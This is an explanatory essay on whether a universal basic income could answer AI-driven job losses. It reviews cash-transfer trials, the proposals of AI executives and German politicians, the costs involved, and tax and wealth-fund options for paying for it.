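Vivalt and colleagues think their results support both sides of the debate. On the favourable reading, participants chose to work about 4% less, and presumably valued the extra free time at about the $1,800 of pay they gave up. Their households were still about $8,200 a year better off. Participants paid little tax, so the government would lose only about 4 cents of revenue for each dollar it handed out. If recipients value each dollar they receive at a dollar, they gain about 96 cents for each dollar the programme costs the government, much as in other cash programmes for poor households.

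On the unfavourable reading, the payments reduced work considerably and brought little benefit in return. Participants did not get better jobs, more degrees, better health or more wealth. In Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), Miller said that governments wanting to improve health should "start with the policies that are actually about health". Rhodes emphasised in the same article that the cash let people meet their own needs and goals.

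The two readings differ mostly on what the payment is for. As support for people with low incomes, the trial's results are fairly reassuring, because most of the money stayed with the household and few people stopped working. They are discouraging if the payment is meant to help people move into better work, which displaced experts may need to do.

The Irish artists cut other work about as much as the Americans did, losing roughly 20 cents of outside earnings for each euro they received, compared with 16 cents per dollar for the American participants themselves. The Irish government welcomed this, because it wanted artists to spend less time on other jobs. The artists also had their art to spend the time on. Some displaced mathematicians and writers might resemble the artists more than the American participants, and use a basic income to continue work that nobody pays for any more. Neither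 trial tested this, because everyone who applied in Ireland was already committed to the arts, and only a fifth of the American participants had a university degree.

### Why a UBI could turn out differently

Supporters of basic income already cite the OpenResearch trial in the debate about AI. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) writes that the small fall in hours challenges claims that unconditional cash inevitably makes people unwilling to work. That is a fair conclusion about the people in the trial, but a UBI would differ from the trial in several ways.

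A payment to everyone could change prices and wages, but a thousand recipients spread over 19 counties are too few to noticeably affect rents or leave employers short of staff. If every adult in Dallas got $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents. If many people cut their hours, employers might have to raise pay, which would draw some of them back to work. Vivalt and colleagues say that measuring such effects would need further research.

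Donors financed the American and German payments, so nobody in either trial paid higher taxes to fund them. Under a national UBI, many people would pay more in extra tax than they received, and higher tax rates could discourage them from working. Support for a basic income in Finland also dropped significantly when people heard how much taxes would have to rise, according to King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists*.

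A permanent payment might reduce work more than a temporary one. Participants knew when the money would stop, so they had a reason to keep a job they would need later. In the standard economic model, they would have saved about 90% of the payment for later years and spent only $95 a month more than the control group. Instead, they used nearly all of it to spend more or work less. The trial may therefore be a better guide to permanent payments than the standard model implies. But leaving a career is harder to reverse than spending a month's money, and few people would do it for a payment that ends after three years.

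Most importantly, jobs were available during the trials. American pay was rising quickly for low-income workers, and someone who quit could expect to find similar work again. No trial has paid a basic income to people whose skilled occupation had disappeared. A payment of $12,000 a year is 40% of what the average household in the American trial earned, but only 8% of an average American software developer's pay. It would prevent some hardship for a developer who lost that work, but it would not replace the lost income.

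### When fewer hours of work matter

If employers can't find enough workers, each hour of work someone gives up means fewer goods or less care for others. It also reduces tax revenue when the government needs more to fund the payment. Workers get about 53% of the income that American businesses produce. If everyone worked 5% less and employers had no more machines than before, output would fall by roughly 2.7%. This lost output is a cost of a UBI, even if people enjoy the time off.

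When a basic income leads people to work less, it reduces output by less if many people are competing for too little work. Suppose there are 100 translators but only enough work to keep 75 busy. If five leave because they have a basic income, clients still get all their translations and the other 95 have more work each. The five gain free time, and others lose almost nothing. Their departure could also help the remaining translators by making it harder for clients to cut their rates.

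If AI could do nearly all work, a drop in working hours would matter even less. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income could fall to 1%. If they then worked 5% less, output would fall by only about 0.05%. The government could also fund the payment by taxing the owners of compute, so the funding would not depend on people continuing to work.

The United States was not in that position in late 2026, when unemployment was 4% and AI had reduced the demand for some skills much more than others. A UBI would go to everyone, including illustrators who had lost their commissions and nurses whose hospitals were short of staff. The same cut in working hours could do almost no harm in illustration but make hospital patients wait longer.

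## Proposals to fund a basic income from AI

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies suggested that governments may one day have to pay everyone a basic income, and Germany's chancellor and digital minister declined to rule it out. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly 50 times Anthropic's revenue. Most of the money would therefore have to come from the rest of the economy, either from today's taxpayers or from future growth.

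### Four premises

People who propose a UBI as a response to AI usually rely on four premises:

1. AI permanently reduces demand for human work.
2. Displaced workers can't retrain fast enough to find other good jobs.
3. AI raises output enough for governments to tax the gains.
4. Cash for everyone works better than help for the people who lose work.

So far, the only strong support for a permanent fall in demand for labour comes from theory, such as Restrepo's model, in which labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Past cases suggest otherwise. For example, young women who could no longer become telephone operators mostly found other jobs. Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years and create about as many, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). The 800,000 jobs are less than 2% of the roughly 46 million in Germany.

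There is better evidence that retraining is slow. Operators over 25 often dropped out of work, few human computers became programmers, and when translators moved to harder texts, machines could soon translate those too. Logan reports in *How is the German gov't planning to regulate AI at work?* that Bärbel Bas, the German labour minister, wants nearly two-thirds of adults aged 25 to 64 to learn to use AI tools at work. This training helps people who keep their jobs, but it doesn't prepare a translator for a new occupation. If slow retraining is the only problem, though, it justifies helping displaced workers for some years, which is much cheaper than paying everyone for ever.

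Output may not grow enough to pay for the UBI. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it would rise by less than a fifth if computers did all of today's cognitive work infinitely well. Even a full fifth of American output would be about $6.4 trillion, and the government would have to collect half of that gain to fund the UBI. In the worst case, AI would be like the dial telephone, which replaced operators without making calls much cheaper. Many people would need support, and there would be little extra income to tax.

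The best argument for paying everyone is that ordinary benefits miss many of the people AI has hurt so far. An illustrator who has lost half of their commissions still has a job, and a graduate who never got a first programming job has no lost wages to replace. Neither can prove that AI was the cause. A universal basic income (UBI) would cover both without requiring proof. It would also go to radiologists who earn more than $500,000 a year, although the government could recover the money through tax.

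Some supporters' case for a basic income doesn't depend on job losses. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, distinguishes compensating people for lost jobs from giving everyone a share of the wealth that AI creates. The second aim would make sense even at full employment, but it is achievable only if AI creates that wealth and there is a way to tax it.

### Amodei, Altman and Musk

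In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats UBI as a last resort. He proposes that governments first measure displacement better, then try to slow it with training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference if they have to take a lower-paid job. He would add long-term income support, possibly a UBI, only if displacement turns out to be large and permanently lowers demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it.

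News reports dropped some of these conditions. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, wrote that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies to fund a UBI, though the conditions appear later in the article.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Amodei's company, Anthropic, recommends wage insurance, training grants and retention incentives if American unemployment is around 5%, and much larger unemployment benefits at around 10%. It considers basic income and public wealth funds only for "unprecedented" unemployment, where Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers. American unemployment was 4% in November, below the lowest of these levels.

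Unemployment is a poor trigger for basic income payments because it doesn't fully reflect the losses AI has caused so far. Translators' pay fell behind while most of them kept working, and employers didn't create jobs that young developers would otherwise have taken. Anthropic recognises this and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income as well, but it doesn't say what change in those figures should lead to action.

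Anthropic sells technology that may displace workers, and it would have to pay some of the taxes Amodei suggests. The company says it is willing to help fund its proposals and has promised $350 million for policy research and a fellowship programme, a one-time sum equal to about $1.30 per American adult. Delaying the expensive measures until unemployment is very high also suits an AI company better than a tax today. Amodei rejects the idea that AI merely needs better marketing and says that people are right to worry.

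Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund the OpenResearch cash trial. According to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), Altman told The Atlantic in May that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. He now favours public wealth funds, which would give citizens a stake in AI companies, or "universal basic compute", which would give each person some computing capacity.

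Restrepo's model provides a reason to prefer ownership to fixed payments. If nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, a fixed payment falls further and further behind the average income, while a fixed percentage of the compute keeps up. A fixed quantity of compute would be a bad substitute for a percentage, because the price of compute falls as chips improve. Altman has favoured shared ownership since at least 2021, when he proposed in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that large companies give 2.5% of their value in shares every year to a fund for all adults. OpenAI would gain from proposals that distribute compute, because recipients would need AI models to run on it.

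Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI and humanoid robots, has made the most generous and least detailed promise. Knight quotes him as saying that work will be optional in less than 20 years and that there will be "universal high income". In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say who would pay. If a high income means $60,000 a year, paying it to every American adult would cost about $16 trillion, or half of what the country now produces. His promise therefore depends on enormous economic growth.

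Donald Trump has taken up a vaguer version of the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that in June he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, who would "become very rich".

### Merz and Wildberger

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, leads the CDU, a conservative party that officially opposes a basic income. At a government conference on 2 November, a journalist asked whether Germany would need one if AI destroyed jobs. Merz said he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about such questions in the coming years, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). He did not endorse a basic income, and Mureithi, who writes for a network that campaigns for one, goes further than Merz did by saying that Merz thinks the question deserves serious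 consideration.

Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister and a fellow CDU politician, is more open to a basic income. In March he mentioned a UBI as part of the answer to labour market disruption but warned that people would go mad if they stayed at home watching videos, osna.fm reported. He was still considering the idea in October, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). His job is to persuade Germans to use AI, so he has a reason to reassure people who fear for their jobs. Neither politician has named an amount or a tax to pay for it.

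### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a UBI of $12,000 a year for each would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. The table compares this with larger and smaller sums, using round figures for 2025 or 2026 unless otherwise noted.

| | Yearly amount | Share needed to pay for the UBI |
|---|---|---|
| US output (GDP) | $32 trillion | 10% |
| Consumer spending | $21 trillion | 15% |
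| Federal revenue | $5.5 trillion | 59% |
| Corporate profits before tax | $4 trillion | 81% |
| Capital gains that people cashed in during 2021, a record year | $2 trillion | 162% |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | about 4,800% |

Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion. Divided equally among all adults, this comes to about $21 a month each, and paying it out would leave the company nothing for salaries or computers. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, Fortune reported in November, so a tax on its operating profit would have raised nothing.

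AI companies are growing fast, and they may make the whole economy grow faster. If American output doubled, the same UBI would cost 5% of GDP instead of 10%. But people would probably expect a larger payment in a country twice as rich. If the payment stayed at the same fraction of average income, it would cost about 10% of GDP however much the economy grew.

### Which taxes could pay for it

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how governments should raise money as AI replaces labour. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council. The Brookings version, *Public finance in the age of AI*, discloses this and says that the company had no input.)

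Most rich countries rely mainly on taxing wages, which would work badly in an economy with little paid work. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is about 42% of output when labour gets 53% of income, roughly its share in American business today. If labour's share fell to 10%, the maximum would be 9.5% of output, at a tax rate of 95%. That would not quite pay for a UBI costing 10% of GDP and would leave nothing for schools or hospitals.

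Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to turn to taxes on consumption. Rich owners of AI companies would pay when they spent their money, even if nobody earned wages. A steady consumption tax also treats spending now and spending later alike, so it doesn't discourage saving. On the figures above, a tax of about 15% on all consumer spending would fund the UBI. Someone who consumed $80,000 a year, which is about the average, would pay $12,000 in tax and get $12,000 back, and anyone who consumed less would gain. That average includes items such as health care that insurers pay for. The rate would have to be higher than 15%, because some spending is hard to tax and people would try to avoid paying.

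A capital gains tax, which Amodei mentions, discourages saving. Suppose someone invests $100 at 5% a year for 20 years. Without tax it grows to $265, but if the government takes half of each year's return, it grows to $164. The longer people save, the more they lose, so they may invest less. Korinek and Lockwood show that, in their model, a consumption tax can raise the same money and leave everyone at least as well off. They would tax the ordinary return on capital only if governments can't raise enough from consumption.

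Taxes on unusually high profits do less to discourage investment. If investors would have built an AI system for a return of 8% and it earns 30% because it has few competitors, the government can tax most of the extra 22 percentage points without stopping the investment. Economists call this extra return a rent. Rents are hard to recognise because an investor who backs ten companies, nine of which fail, needs a very large profit from the tenth to break even.

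A compute tax falls on the machines that run AI, so companies build fewer of them, while a token tax falls on the text or images that an AI system produces. Korinek and Lockwood would charge the token tax only to final consumers, as an ordinary sales tax, because taxing business use would push companies towards more expensive ways of doing the same work. Some people would welcome that, since the more expensive way may be to employ someone. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes can steer companies towards technology that helps workers, but expect this to stop working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless.

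The blog post *UBI* (2025) discusses a token tax on AI companies, which Amodei suggested in an interview with Axios in May 2025. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about 63 cents a month for each adult. Exempting businesses, which are many of Anthropic's customers, would have reduced that amount.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all they earn, so a consumption tax would collect very little. The government would have to tax the AI's capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how impatient people are. If people value next year's consumption 4% less than this year's, the government should take 4% of the capital each year. With other standard assumptions and very fast growth, the rate rises to about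 11%.

### Companies that move, and countries without AI companies

A company can avoid a tax on compute by building its data centres abroad, and it can often shift its reported profits abroad even more easily. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main rules. A country that taxed AI companies much more heavily than its neighbours could lose the companies and the revenue.

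Consumption taxes are harder to escape because they depend on where the customer lives. A German who subscribes to an American chatbot already pays German value-added tax on it. Countries with no AI companies can therefore raise some money from AI services, and they can tax the local businesses that become more profitable by using them. Wildberger hopes for revenue from such businesses and wants Germany to become a leading user of AI. Taxing the American companies' own sales is more difficult. Several European countries tax digital services, and the American government has threatened tariffs in response.

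Poorer countries would have fewer ways to fund a basic income. Bangladeshi freelancers who write and design for foreign clients could lose their work to American AI. A UBI for Americans would pay them nothing, and their own government would have little AI spending to tax. Amodei calls for democracies to coordinate economic support because unemployment in one country can spread to others. His essay doesn't propose that countries with AI companies fund incomes in countries without them.

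A government can also receive part of the profits from AI by owning shares in AI companies, wherever they are based. Norway invests its oil money abroad and already holds large stakes in American technology companies. This option is open mainly to countries that are rich from something other than AI.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from its permanent fund since 1982. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state's constitution to set aside at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. The fund bought shares, bonds and property, and by 2025 it was worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

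The fund's dividend is permanent and universal, so it can show effects on work that the three-year trials could not. Economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found no effect on total employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Total employment likely held up in part because Alaskans spend the dividend in local shops, which then need more staff. The dividend is far too small to live on, so the result may not hold for $1,000 a month.

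Alaska's fund paid its first dividend, $1,000, in 1982. The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, which bought less than a third as much. Dividends were often higher in between, but as oil revenue fell, politicians started using the fund's earnings for schools and other services. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend's size depends on the annual budget. So a public fund doesn't guarantee a rising income, even when it is as popular with voters as Alaska's.

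A national fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need about $65 trillion to give every American adult $1,000 a month. That is roughly what all the companies on American stock markets were worth at the end of 2025. Each trillion dollars in the fund would pay each adult about $15 a month. Knight quotes the economist Robert Reich's suggestion of a fund that owns half of all shares in AI companies. If those companies were worth $10 trillion in total, the fund could pay each adult about $77 a month.

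Alaska also had the advantage of already owning the land with the oil. The American government would have to buy shares in AI companies, receive them as gifts or take them as a tax. Korinek and Lockwood still see a good reason to start early, because shares act as insurance. If AI stalls, the fund earns little but most people keep their wages. If AI takes over most work, shares are likely to rise in value as wages and taxes on wages shrink. A government that waited until then would have to pay much more for the same shares.

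### Is it too early?

Current job figures are the simplest reason to wait. Germany's Institute for Employment Research found that AI had not eliminated a notable number of jobs in Germany (ntv, *IAB-Studie*, 2026). Experts at a parliamentary hearing in September said AI was currently changing jobs rather than destroying them (Bundestag, *Experten sehen in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller“*, 2026).

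Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the organisation behind the German cash trial, argues that a basic income should be in place before a labour market crisis begins, and Mureithi agrees. This is a convincing reason to start preparing early, because Alaskans waited six years from the vote to the first cheque, and a fund that buys shares needs much longer to grow. The argument is less convincing as a reason to start payments now, which would require a large tax rise while most people can still find work and many employers need workers.

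### Depending on the owners of AI

In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance in Berlin, fears that a basic income would make people expendable. She argues that workers are more secure when others depend on them, because a government or company that doesn't need people's work can stop paying them. She would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce good working conditions.

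A minimum wage does little for freelancers, and it gives employers another reason to use AI where AI can do the job. But the danger Bryson describes is real. Pensioners also live on state payments, and those payments are safe partly because pensioners vote in large numbers and partly because the state can tax workers. If a few companies produced most of the income, they could threaten to leave or fund political campaigns against the tax.

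Reich hopes that AI executives will support redistribution because they need customers who can afford their products. This need gives people some bargaining power for now, but they would lose it in the future that Korinek and Lockwood describe, where AI systems themselves use most of what they produce.

Shares that people hold in their own names might be safer than cash payments, because courts usually protect property better than benefits. In Alaska, the state owns the fund that pays residents a dividend, and the governor's cut to that dividend in 2016 was legal.

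### Status and purpose

Money doesn't replace everything people get from a job. Amodei considers meaning and purpose more important than income in the end, but thinks policy can only give society more time to find an answer. He is optimistic because people still devote their lives to chess even though machines play it better.

Governments could require people to work, study or volunteer in exchange for the money. According to research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which Korinek and Lockwood cite, this makes sense if work has benefits that people overlook, such as the structure it gives their day, or benefits for others, such as a more stable society. Otherwise people are better off choosing freely. Whether a requirement makes sense probably varies from person to person, since the Irish artists put their extra time into their art and the Americans put most of theirs into leisure.

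AI would take away a mathematician's purpose if it proved the theorems first, but a universal basic income can't do so by itself because recipients can still work. A mathematician who carried on unpaid would still miss the colleagues, students and reputation that came with a university post.

### Wage insurance and public services

Wage insurance can pay far more than a UBI to someone who loses a well-paid job and finds a lower-paid one. A software developer whose pay falls from $148,000 to $80,000 a year would get $68,000 a year under Amodei's definition, but only $12,000 from the UBI. If five million people had moved to jobs that paid $30,000 a year less on average, covering their full losses would cost $150 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the UBI's cost.

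The United States has tried a much less generous version, which covered workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to about $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that people just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner than slightly younger people and earned more in the long run. The scheme helped because there were other jobs to take. It would do nothing for someone who can't find a job or for a graduate who never had a wage to insure, and it would be hard to apply to freelancers whose income changes every month.

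Reich's list of alternatives also includes childcare, care for the elderly and health care. A government that hired more carers would create jobs directly, because people still do this work, whereas people might spend much of a UBI on goods that machines make. But a translator who lost their job would still need money for rent, even with free childcare, and many displaced experts wouldn't want care jobs or be good at them.
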